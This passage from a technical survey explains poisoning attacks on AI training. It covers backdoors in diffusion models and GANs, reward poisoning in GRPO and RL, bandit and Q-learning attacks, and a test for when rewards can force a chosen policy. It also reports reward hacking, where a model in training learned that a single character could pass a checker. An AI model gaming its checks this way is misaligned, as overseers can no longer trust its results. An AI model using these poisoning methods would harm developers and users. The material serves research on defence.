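In some attacks on image generators, the attacker controls the training. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) studies an attacker who trains a model, or fine-tunes someone else's, and publishes it for others to download. The model generates normal images from ordinary noise, but produces one fixed image if the starting noise contains a trigger.

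To get this result, the attacker changes how training adds noise. With $a_t$ for the share of the image left at step $t$, the two procedures are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{clean:}\quad x_t&=a_t\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;\epsilon\\ \text{backdoored:}\quad x_t&=a_t\,y+(1-a_t)\,r+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;\epsilon\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is a normal training image, $y$ is the picture the attacker wants, and $r$ is an image containing the trigger. As $a_t$ falls to zero, the clean version becomes pure noise and the backdoored version becomes noise mixed with $r$. The loss for poisoned examples has an extra term that trains the model to generate $y$ from noise mixed with $r$.

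Chou and colleagues report that a poison rate of 5% is enough, but that figure has little relevance to an attacker who can only submit images. The developer's software adds the noise, and a submitted image can't make it mix in $r$ or change the loss. If the attacker submitted copies of $y$, they would be ordinary training images and might just make the model generate $y$ more often. The attacker must also get the trigger into the starting noise or into an image that the user asks the model to edit, but a text-to-image service normally generates the starting noise itself.

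Much of the early literature makes similar assumptions. *TrojDiff* (2023) also changes the noising process and the training objective. According to *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), *TrojDiff* mixes in the trigger on a separate schedule, while Chou and colleagues reuse the model's existing one. Pan and colleagues reviewed five earlier attacks that had been described as poisoning, and all five changed the training objective. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, includes one that edits the model directly, so a poison rate is almost meaningless for it.

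Backdoors in GANs have relied on similar access. Mohus and colleagues describe two attacks on GANs and similar models that put the trigger either in the training images or in the random numbers the network turns into an image. Both change the loss to link the trigger to the attacker's target, which an outsider who only submits data can't do. Another attack taught a model to turn red traffic lights green, but the attacker had to control matching pairs of input and output images. Mohus and colleagues claim that every existing backdoor in a generative model needs control of the training or of paired inputs and outputs. That claim is too strong, because the logo attacks with a trigger phrase needed only altered images and captions.

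A user who downloads a suspect diffusion model can limit pixel values to their normal range at every step of generation, which takes little computation. Chou and colleagues found that this could disable their backdoor. They also found that a method that searched the model for suspicious neurons depended too much on its settings to be reliable.

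## How does altering a reward differ from altering training text?

In nearly all the training attacks described so far, the attacker supplied examples and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, so an attacker who can change only the rewards can influence which of those outputs the model learns to repeat, but can't supply examples.

### Two learning rules

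Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the output $y$ after the prompt $x$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the basic form of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, move the parameters. With the signs arranged so that both show the direction of the update, the rules are

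$$\begin{aligned}\text{supervised:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]\\ \text{policy gradient:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes an output more likely. In the supervised rule, the output $y^*$ comes from the dataset $D$, so an attacker who poisons the dataset writes that output. In the policy gradient, the model generates $y$, and the reward $r$ only sets how strongly training reinforces it.

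Altering a reward differs most from altering training text when the target output is improbable. Suppose the target is a single token with probability $p$. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. According to the formula in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), a supervised step raises the score of the token in the training text in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.999 if $p$ is 0.001. A policy gradient that gives a reward of 1 for the target and 0 for anything else raises the target's score in proportion to $p(1-p)$ on average, which is only about 0.001, because the model produces the target about once in a thousand samples.

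Wu and colleagues show that supervised training amounts to a policy gradient with an extra weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the training text. They consider this weight a flaw because it can make training unstable and the model worse at new problems. It also helps an attacker, because a few examples can teach a model to write something it would otherwise almost never write.

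The gap grows quickly as targets get longer. If a command has ten tokens, each with probability 0.1 given the ones before it, supervised training gives every token a push of 0.9, but the model would write the whole command by chance only once in ten billion tries.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO, the method that trained the command-line agents described earlier, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage:

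$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that one output in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so

$$A_{\text{rewarded}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.331}\approx 2.65,\qquad A_{\text{others}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.331}\approx -0.38$$

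(Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives 2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. Because advantages depend only on the differences between rewards, an attacker who adds the same amount to all eight also has no effect.

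For rewards with only two values, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give a simpler formula. If $n^+$ outputs get the higher reward and $n^-$ the lower one, the advantages are

$$A^+=\sqrt{n^-/n^+},\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$$

Advantage depends only on the counts, so a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a careful solution in the same group. A falsely rewarded output would get it too.

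Under this formula, the effect of one false reward also depends on how many of the other outputs succeed. If the attacker falsely rewards the target and the other seven outputs have failed, the target's advantage is 2.65. The advantage is 1 if three of the others have succeeded and 0 if all seven have. In that last case, if rewards can only be 0 or 1, the attacker would also have to change the other seven rewards to 0 to bring the advantage back to 2.65.

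The total change in reward is a poor measure of budget here. If only one of the eight outputs is rewarded, its advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1,000. If all eight have earned 1, raising one of them to 1.01 also gives it an advantage of 2.65, apart from the effect of a small constant that most software adds to the standard deviation before dividing. If the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in the version used by *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the reward of 1,000 gives an advantage of 875 and the reward of 1.01 gives 0.00875.

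### Outputs that the model rarely produces

If the target has probability $p$, the chance that a group contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^G\approx Gp\quad\text{when } Gp \text{ is small}$$

With $p=0.001$ and $G=8$, about 8 in every 1,000 groups contain a target output. With $p=0.00001$, about one in 12,500 does. In all the other groups, the attacker has no target output to reward. The large advantage of a rare success doesn't make up for how seldom it occurs. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the expected learning signal shrinks in proportion to the success rate.

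Honest developers have the same problem with hard questions, because a model that rarely answers correctly gives them few correct answers to reward. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered only 0.08% of school maths problems correctly under one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one, leaving only about 40 useful groups in a run of 6,400. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task where the model never produced a correct answer, and the success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four worked in a setting where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

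A long training run gives the model more chances to produce the attacker's target output, but only the chances on prompts where the attacker wants that output count. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, or about 9.2 million outputs in one pass. A target output with a probability of 0.00001 per sample on every question would appear about 92 times. If the attacker wants it only when a trigger is present, and 144 of the questions contain the trigger, the expected number of useful appearances is about 0.09.

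Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it already does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the base model could already sample the reasoning that models produced after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training mostly reinforced answers that were already likely, including wrong ones when the right answer was rare. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that training can raise a negligible probability until the output appears in practice. A model can be taught a target output that starts with a probability of 0.00001, but it has to produce that output at least once or learn to produce it from rewards on similar outputs.

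The same limit can protect a backdoor that is already in the model. If the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, the model never produces the bad behaviour and no reward can discourage it. This may partly explain why clean GRPO training hardly weakened the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

### Making the target more likely

The most direct way for an attacker to get past the sampling limit is to poison the data used in earlier fine-tuning. A few poisoned examples might raise the target's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, which is still too low for most tests to detect. But the target would then appear in about a hundred times as many groups, where altered rewards could reinforce it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about training without an attacker, where a small rise in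 a very low success rate can make many more groups useful.

Prompts can have the same effect. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a different prompt raised the success rate from 0.08% to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to provide a training signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to complete, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints to hard questions. An attacker who controls the prompts could try either method, but the model would also have to produce the target later without the help.

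Graded rewards can teach a long target one piece at a time. With the ten-token command, if the attacker can reward an output only for starting with the right token, 57% of groups of eight will contain one that qualifies. Once that token is common, the attacker can start rewarding the next. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes a harmless version, in which an extra reward for diversity restores a learning signal when all the answers are equally correct. The grades must depend on something the model actually does, though. Two of the four methods that failed in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* scored intermediate steps, but they estimated those scores from how often the model went on to succeed, which it never did.

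### The pull towards the starting model

Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For a plain policy gradient, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the target starts at a probability of 0.00001 and earns 1, while every other output earns 0. The best policy produces the target 0.15% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.2, 18% if it is 0.1, and more than 99.9% if it is 0.05. A strong penalty can therefore hold an attack back, but a weak one barely matters once the model has found the target. An attacker who can set the reward to 10 instead of 1 cancels out a penalty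 ten times as strong. (With GRPO the numbers would differ, because it rescales the rewards.)

The reference model may also change. In *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO, the current policy becomes the reference at the start of each round, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy all the way back to the original model. Some developers omit the penalty. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) found in *Hail to the Thief* that adding a penalty was not enough to stop their attack on training shared between several participants.

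*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, only the penalty can change the model. If an attacker's target rarely appears, training may therefore undo some of the attacker's earlier progress during the long stretches without it.

### Where an attacker can act

Rewards pass through several hands before they reach the learner, and the sensible unit of budget depends on where the attacker gets in.

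| Access point | What the attacker changes | Natural unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reward values | the number the learner receives for an output or a step | number of altered rewards, or their total change |
| Comparisons behind a reward model | which of two outputs counts as better | number or share of comparisons |
| Answer key | the stored answer to a question | number or share of questions |
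| Checker | the program that compares an output with the stored answer or runs tests on it | share of outputs whose reward changes |
| Prompts | the questions on which the model practises | number or share of prompts |
| Rollouts of other participants | whole outputs that the model then learns from | share of the outputs in a group or batch |

A small change in one of these units can be a large change in another. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) defines the reward as a function of the model's answer and the stored one. Altering one stored answer therefore affects the reward for every output to that question, which would be 64 outputs per pass in *DeepSeekMath*. Altering the checker can affect every question. A poisoned comparison has a less direct effect, because the reward model learns from it along with all the honest comparisons and then scores outputs that nobody has compared.

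Changing the answer key is also limited by what the model samples. If the attacker replaces the right answer with a wrong one that the model never gives, every output gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. But if the wrong answer is a mistake the model often makes, training will reinforce it.

Shared training is an exception, because the attacker does write outputs. Blagoev and colleagues consider participants who send each other their answers and train on the combined set. The attacker submits a solution with the correct final answer and something malicious in the reasoning. The reward depends mainly on the answer and format, so the solution gets full reward. Its single advantage then applies to every token, including the malicious ones. In most of their tests, one participant in four was malicious. If that participant supplied three of the twelve answers in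 a group and only those three were correct, each would have an advantage of 1.73, but if the honest answers were all correct too, the advantage would be 0.

*PubSwap* (Nayak, Askin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar exchange to help organisations train together without sharing private data. It describes learning from other models' answers as closer to supervised fine-tuning. The model can learn malicious text that it didn't sample itself, so the usual sampling limit doesn't apply.

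### Reward hacking has no attacker

A model can also learn bad behaviour from a reward that nobody has tampered with, by exploiting a flaw already in it. This is called reward hacking. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small language model that checked another model's answers to maths problems during training. After about 450 rounds, the checker's scores rose well above those of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a reference. The model in training had learned that a single character, or a long stretch of meaningless text, could pass as a correct answer.

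*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why this happens. Training maximises the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and a wrong answer that it accepts gets the same reward as a right one. Such flaws are easy to introduce by accident. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built checkers with the kinds of fault found in practice, on a task where the researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. When trained with one of these checkers, the model lost some true reward in every repeated run.

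In reward poisoning, unlike reward hacking, somebody chooses the target behaviour and tampers with the reward to produce it. An attacker might plant a flaw in the checker and wait for the model to find it. The developer would then see much the same symptoms as in reward hacking, so an experiment on reward poisoning needs a comparison run with the original reward to show how much of the bad behaviour would have appeared anyway.

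Wrong rewards are also common without any attack. *DeepSeekMath* cites a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels are wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can make all the errors favour the same behaviour. Corrupting 1% of rewards could therefore do more harm than a much higher rate of random error.

### Five assumptions to test

The research on poisoned text relies on five assumptions that may not hold for rewards:

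- Does the attacker write the output? This is true of poisoned documents and of shared rollouts. With the other access points, the attacker usually has to wait for the model to produce something worth rewarding.
- Are the data fixed before training? A poisoned document stays the same throughout, but rollouts change with the policy. Once the target becomes more common, the attacker has more chances to reward it. If the attack stops, honest rewards also have more chances to discourage it.
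- Is the poison count the right unit? About 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor across a wide range of corpus sizes. A single false reward in GRPO can have a large effect or none, depending on the rest of the group, so the same count could give very different results.
- Can any output be taught? Supervised training can raise the probability of any text that the attacker writes. Altered rewards may work only for behaviour that the model already shows now and then, or that the attacker can build up in small steps.
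- Is clean behaviour easy to preserve? Many text backdoors left it almost unchanged. But *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so reinforcing one output counts against the others. If four of eight answers are correct, each has an advantage of 1. Falsely rewarding one wrong answer lowers that to 0.77. Honest rewards on prompts without the trigger could repair some of the damage, or the attacker might have to spend part of the budget on hiding it.

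## When can altered rewards force an agent to learn a chosen policy?

A bandit algorithm is the simplest learner that trains on rewards. It repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, and observes only the chosen arm's reward.

Suppose arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.9, arm 2 gives 0.5, and an attacker wants the learner to settle on arm 2. Whenever the learner pulls arm 1, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward, so arm 1 appears to give 0.4 on average. A good learner soon stops pulling arm 1. If the learner pulls arm 1 in 200 of 10,000 rounds, the attacker alters 2% of the rewards, by a total of 200 × 0.5 = 100.

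The attacker could instead add 0.5 to the reward whenever the learner pulls arm 2. Arm 2 would then appear better by the same 0.1, but the attacker would have to alter rewards in 9,800 rounds instead of 200, for a total change of 4,900. Lowering the other arms' rewards requires almost no further changes once the learner mostly pulls arm 2, because that attack leaves arm 2's rewards alone.

### Attacks on bandits

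In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved that the total change to rewards in such an attack over $T$ rounds can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Many standard bandit algorithms pull an inferior arm only about $\log T$ times, and the attacker alters rewards only on those pulls. At that rate, the 200 pulls in 10,000 rounds would become about 250 in 100,000 rounds, so ten times as much training would raise the total change from 100 to 125.

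Subtracting a fixed amount works only if it exceeds the true gap between the arms' average rewards. If the attacker had subtracted 0.3, arm 1 would still have appeared to have an average reward of 0.6, and the learner would have kept pulling it. Jun and colleagues therefore designed attacks that don't require knowing the arms' true average rewards. The attacker keeps its own averages and subtracts just enough to hold the other arms below a cautious estimate of the target's average.

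They attacked two common algorithms. One, ε-greedy, usually picks the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the arm with the highest total of its average and a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that arm more. In a simulation with two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1, the attack made ε-greedy choose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB chose the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, but in only 156 rounds without it.

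Making each alteration larger can reduce the total change an attacker must make to the rewards. In the analysis of UCB, the number of unwanted pulls is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin by which the target arm appears better. Subtracting 1.0 instead of 0.5 in the first example would double the change per unwanted pull but widen the margin from 0.1 to 0.6. The learner would make about 36 times fewer unwanted pulls, so the total change would be about 18 times smaller. However, arm 1's average reward would then appear to be −0.1, which is impossible if rewards can't be negative. Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of an alteration, and say that bounded rewards would need a new analysis.

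Their attacker also has to see which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward, then edit that reward before the learner receives it. They argue that this is realistic in large recommendation systems, where separate components choose an article, record the click and update the model. The timing matters because a bandit algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues designed the same year resists an attacker who must decide how to alter every arm's reward before the learner chooses an arm.

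Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, later reduced the attack cost from logarithmic growth to $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved the first lower bound on the cost of such an attack. Adversarial bandit algorithms, which make no assumption about how rewards arise, are also vulnerable. They are designed to do well on the rewards they receive, and an attacker can make those differ from the true ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) describes an attack that works without knowing which of these algorithms the victim uses, and proves that no other attack without that knowledge can have a cost that grows more slowly.

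### Limits on the size of each change

In most reinforcement learning, an action affects the agent's next situation, or state, as well as its immediate reward. The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus all the rewards that follow if the agent then acts as well as it can. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later and 81% as much if it comes two steps later.

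Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values and updates one entry after each step. They proved that, after enough training, the attacker can't keep any estimate further than this from its true value $Q^*$:

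$$|Q_t(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|\le\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the attacker can shift an action's value by at most $10\Delta$, because small changes at every step add up. Lowering the right action's value by $10\Delta$ and raising the wrong one's by $10\Delta$ closes a gap of at most $20\Delta$. If the right action's value is higher by 1, the attack must fail whenever $\Delta$ is below 0.05, however long it goes on.

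Writing $G$ for the largest such gap across the states the attacker cares about, the two thresholds are

$$\Delta_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G,\qquad \Delta_{\text{succeed}}=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G$$

An attacker with a limit above the second threshold can certainly force the target policy. For $G=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95, and the theory doesn't establish whether an attacker with a limit between them can succeed. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. This helps if the attacker's limit is fixed, as when each user can change a rating by only one star.

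The running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. The lower threshold is 0.0069 and the upper is 0.132. In simulations, attacks with a limit of 0.1 also succeeded, so exceeding the upper threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

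### Adapting to the learner

In the simplest attack on Q-learning, the attacker fixes a new set of rewards in advance and waits for the agent to learn from them. This can take a very long time if the agent has to reach a state it rarely visits. For example, in a row of states where the agent prefers to go right, its chance of reaching the far left by accident shrinks exponentially with the length of the row.

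An adaptive attacker reads the agent's table of values at every step and uses it to decide how to alter the reward. It first rewards the agent for moving towards a target state, then for taking the target action there. If there are several target states, it starts with the one farthest from the agent's usual starting point, so that later training doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. This is like teaching a language model a long command one token at a time.

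Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of steps an adaptive attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided the attacker targets few states and can make large enough changes. Their only bound for fixed attacks is exponential. In experiments on rows of 3 to 12 states, the time needed grew roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack and linearly for adaptive attacks.

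In the five-state example, the adaptive attack left the agent off target for an average of 30.4 steps out of 100,000, compared with 9,430 for the fixed attack. These figures overstate the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed attacker by only 0.2. When both had a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. But raising the limit helped fixed attacks only slightly, while the best adaptive attack needed 13 steps with a limit of 1.

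The researchers found that best attack by training the attacker with reinforcement learning too. An attacker trained from scratch never achieved all the target actions, but one that started from the hand-designed strategy improved on it. In one task on a 10 × 10 grid, it cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

### Changing rewards or changing the world

These experiments measure an attack by the number of steps the agent spends off target, not by how much the attacker changed the rewards. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) measured the size of the changes. Their attacker knows the environment but not the victim's algorithm, and can alter either the rewards or the probabilities of moving from one state to another (the transitions). In a stock-management problem, for example, an attacker might find it easier to manipulate demand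 than the recorded profits.

One victim receives the altered environment in full and calculates the best policy for it. To succeed, the attacker must make the target policy better than every other policy by a chosen margin. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,575 others, but Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to beat the 30 that differ from the target in a single state. For each of these, lowering the reward of the differing action by the following amount is sufficient:

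$$\frac{\text{advantage over the target policy}+\text{margin}}{\text{share of time spent in that state}}$$

Suppose one of these policies earns 0.1 more per step than the target, and the attacker wants it to earn 0.02 less. If the policy spends 20% of its time in the state where it differs from the target, lowering the reward there by 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 is enough. If it spends only 2% of its time there, the attacker must lower the reward by 0.12/0.02 = 6.

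An attack on this victim through rewards is always possible, but an attack through transitions may not be. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, no change to the transitions can make the second action better. The researchers also attacked a victim that learns while it acts, and concluded that an attacker can easily teach such a victim any target policy under mild conditions.

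That conclusion depends on how large the altered rewards can be. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) considered learners whose regret, the total reward missed by not following the best policy from the start, grows as slowly as possible. If rewards are unbounded, an attacker can force any policy on these learners with a total change to the rewards that grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of training. Training ten times as long therefore raises this limit by a factor of about 3.2. If rewards are bounded, altering them can't guarantee success.

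Suppose a bandit's rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the target arm always gives 0. The attacker can lower the other arms' rewards only to 0, which creates a tie. To make the target win, it has to raise the target's reward every time the learner pulls that arm, so the total tampering grows in proportion to the length of training. Rangi and colleagues found that attackers could get around the bounds by also changing the actions the agent carries out. The total tampering is then again about $\sqrt T$, but the attacker needs much deeper access.

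### An exact test

These results give conditions under which an attack works, and some examples where it can't. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a test that distinguishes these cases for the whole class of linear Markov decision processes. In these problems, a list of $d$ numbers called features, $\phi(s,a)$, describes each action in each state. The reward at step $h$ is the sum of the features weighted by hidden parameters $\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities also depend linearly on the features.

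The features matter because the learner uses the same parameters for every action. If an attacker changes the learner's estimate for one action, the estimates for other actions change too.

Training consists of $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. A problem is attackable for a target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. To apply the test, one looks for false parameters $\theta^\dagger_h$ that make the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ win by the largest possible margin $\epsilon$:

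$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^*=\max\ \epsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)\quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)\\
&\langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta^\dagger_h\rangle=\langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta_h\rangle\\
&\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2\le\sqrt d
\end{aligned}$$

The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach. The first makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\epsilon$, counting both immediate and later rewards. The second keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the attacker alters nothing when the learner takes that action. The third limits the size of the false parameters, and so the size of each alteration. It doesn't keep every reward between 0 and 1, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their proof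 also works if the third condition limits each alteration directly instead.

The problem is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*$ is positive. Standard software can compute $\epsilon^*$ when there are finitely many states and actions, because the program is convex, as is the attacker's problem for linear forecasts.

### Two targets, one attackable

For example, in a one-step problem with true parameters (0.9, 0.1), two rival actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they earn 0.9 and 0.1. The target action has features (0.5, 0.5) and earns 0.5.

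If the attacker makes the parameters appear to be $(a,b)$, the rivals earn $a$ and $b$, and the target earns their average. That average can't exceed the larger of $a$ and $b$, so the target can never be strictly best. The attacker's best option is to make all three actions earn 0.5, which gives $\epsilon^*=0$, so the problem is not attackable. An uncertainty bonus like the one in UCB doesn't help the attacker in linear problems, because the target's bonus can't exceed the average of its rivals' bonuses.

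Now suppose the target's features are (0.7, 0.7). It earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.7, which is 0.2 less than the better rival. The second condition requires $0.7(a+b)=0.7$, so $a+b=1$. The attacker wants the larger of $a$ and $b$ to be as small as possible, so it picks (0.5, 0.5). Both rivals then appear to earn 0.5 while the target still earns 0.7, so $\epsilon^*=0.2$.

To do this, the attacker has to lower the better rival's reward by 0.4 and raise the worse one's by 0.4. The increase is needed to keep the rewards consistent. If the attacker left the worse rival at 0.1, the rivals' rewards would imply parameters of (0.5, 0.1), which predict a reward of only 0.42 for the target.

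The outcome also depends on how the learner represents the actions. If it kept a separate entry for each of the three actions in the first case, the attacker could lower the first action's reward from 0.9 to 0.4, and the learner would choose the target action, whose true reward is 0.5. The attack is impossible in the first case because the actions there share features. Supervised training on poisoned text has no equivalent obstacle in principle, since the attacker writes the output.

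### Why the test works

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker uses the false parameters to calculate a reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy, and otherwise does nothing. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary problem in which the target is best by at least $\epsilon^*$. Each departure adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to its regret, so

$$\text{number of departures}\le\frac{\text{regret}}{\epsilon^*}$$

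In the second case, suppose the learner's regret after $T$ episodes is $\sqrt T$. After 10,000 episodes its regret is 100, so it has departed from the target at most 500 times, and the attacker has changed rewards by at most 500 × 0.4 = 200 in total. After a million episodes, a hundred times as many, that limit is 2,000, only ten times as high.

To prove the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues suppose that an attack succeeds even though $\epsilon^*$ is negative, with total alterations that grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The learner then follows the target in nearly every episode, so the alterations' effect on the average reward it observes for the target's actions shrinks to zero. Its estimates of the rewards along the target's path therefore approach the true values, yet it still ranks the target above every alternative. These estimates can be used to construct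 false parameters that meet all three conditions with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that the best margin, $\epsilon^*$, is negative. When $\epsilon^*$ is exactly zero, the argument is shorter and considers only attacks of the kind the program describes.

This second half of the proof concerns one learner, LSVI-UCB, which extends UCB to problems with states. One resistant learner is enough to show that a problem isn't attackable, since the definition requires an attack to succeed against every learner. A problem that the researchers call "intrinsically robust" might therefore still be vulnerable with a different learner. They describe LSVI-UCB as a standard algorithm, but in the proof they change one of its settings so that it pulls its estimates towards zero more strongly as training goes on. They prove that the modified version is still a no-regret learner.

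The test agrees with some earlier results. With one step, it gives the condition that Wang, Xu and Wang found for linear bandits in 2022. It also gives a margin of −0.1 for an example that Rangi and colleagues built to show that bounded rewards can defeat an attack. For problems with a separate table entry for every action, the paper derives a positive margin whenever $\Delta$ is above the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues. Attacks can also succeed below that threshold, as they did in the five-state example, but those attacks could keep altering the target's own reward, which the new test doesn't allow.

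When a target policy fails the test, an attacker can sometimes force a similar policy that passes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to search a set of acceptable policies for one that does. If the policies in the set don't all reach the same states, the attacker must test each one separately.

An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can first spend about $\sqrt T$ episodes steering the learner towards the target while collecting data, then use the data to design the main attack. Under several further assumptions, including one about the type of learner, the total budget needed grows at most as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as much training would raise this bound about 5.6 times. An attack may still exist even if this method fails to find one.

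### Testing it on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues took three control tasks and a small grid game called FrozenLake, and used a neural network to learn features that made each task approximately linear. In Half-Cheetah, one of the control tasks, a simulated robot should learn to run forwards, but the attacker wants it to run backwards. Because the feature learning is random, different runs on the same task produced different sets of features, some attackable and some not. They used early stopping and hand-tuned settings to collect 100 sets of each kind per task, then attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

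The experiments tested two predictions. In attackable cases, the attacker should alter the rewards less over time and the victim should show the target behaviour. In robust cases, neither should happen. The table gives the share of cases that matched the prediction.

| Task | Attackable: spending slowed | Attackable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: spending did not slow | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
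|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcomes well, but the results for attackable cases are stronger evidence than those for robust ones, because the same program produced both the prediction and the attack. When the program finds no winning parameters, an attack based on it is likely to fail, but a different attack might do better. Even with the attack used in these trials, the target behaviour appeared in 7 to 12% of the robust cases.

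The measures are also rough. The researchers fitted a straight line to the amount of tampering over the first 500 time steps and checked whether later tampering fell below it, which can't establish how the amount grows in the long run. In FrozenLake, they counted the attack as successful if the agent failed to reach its original goal, so an agent that had learned nothing would also have counted as a success.

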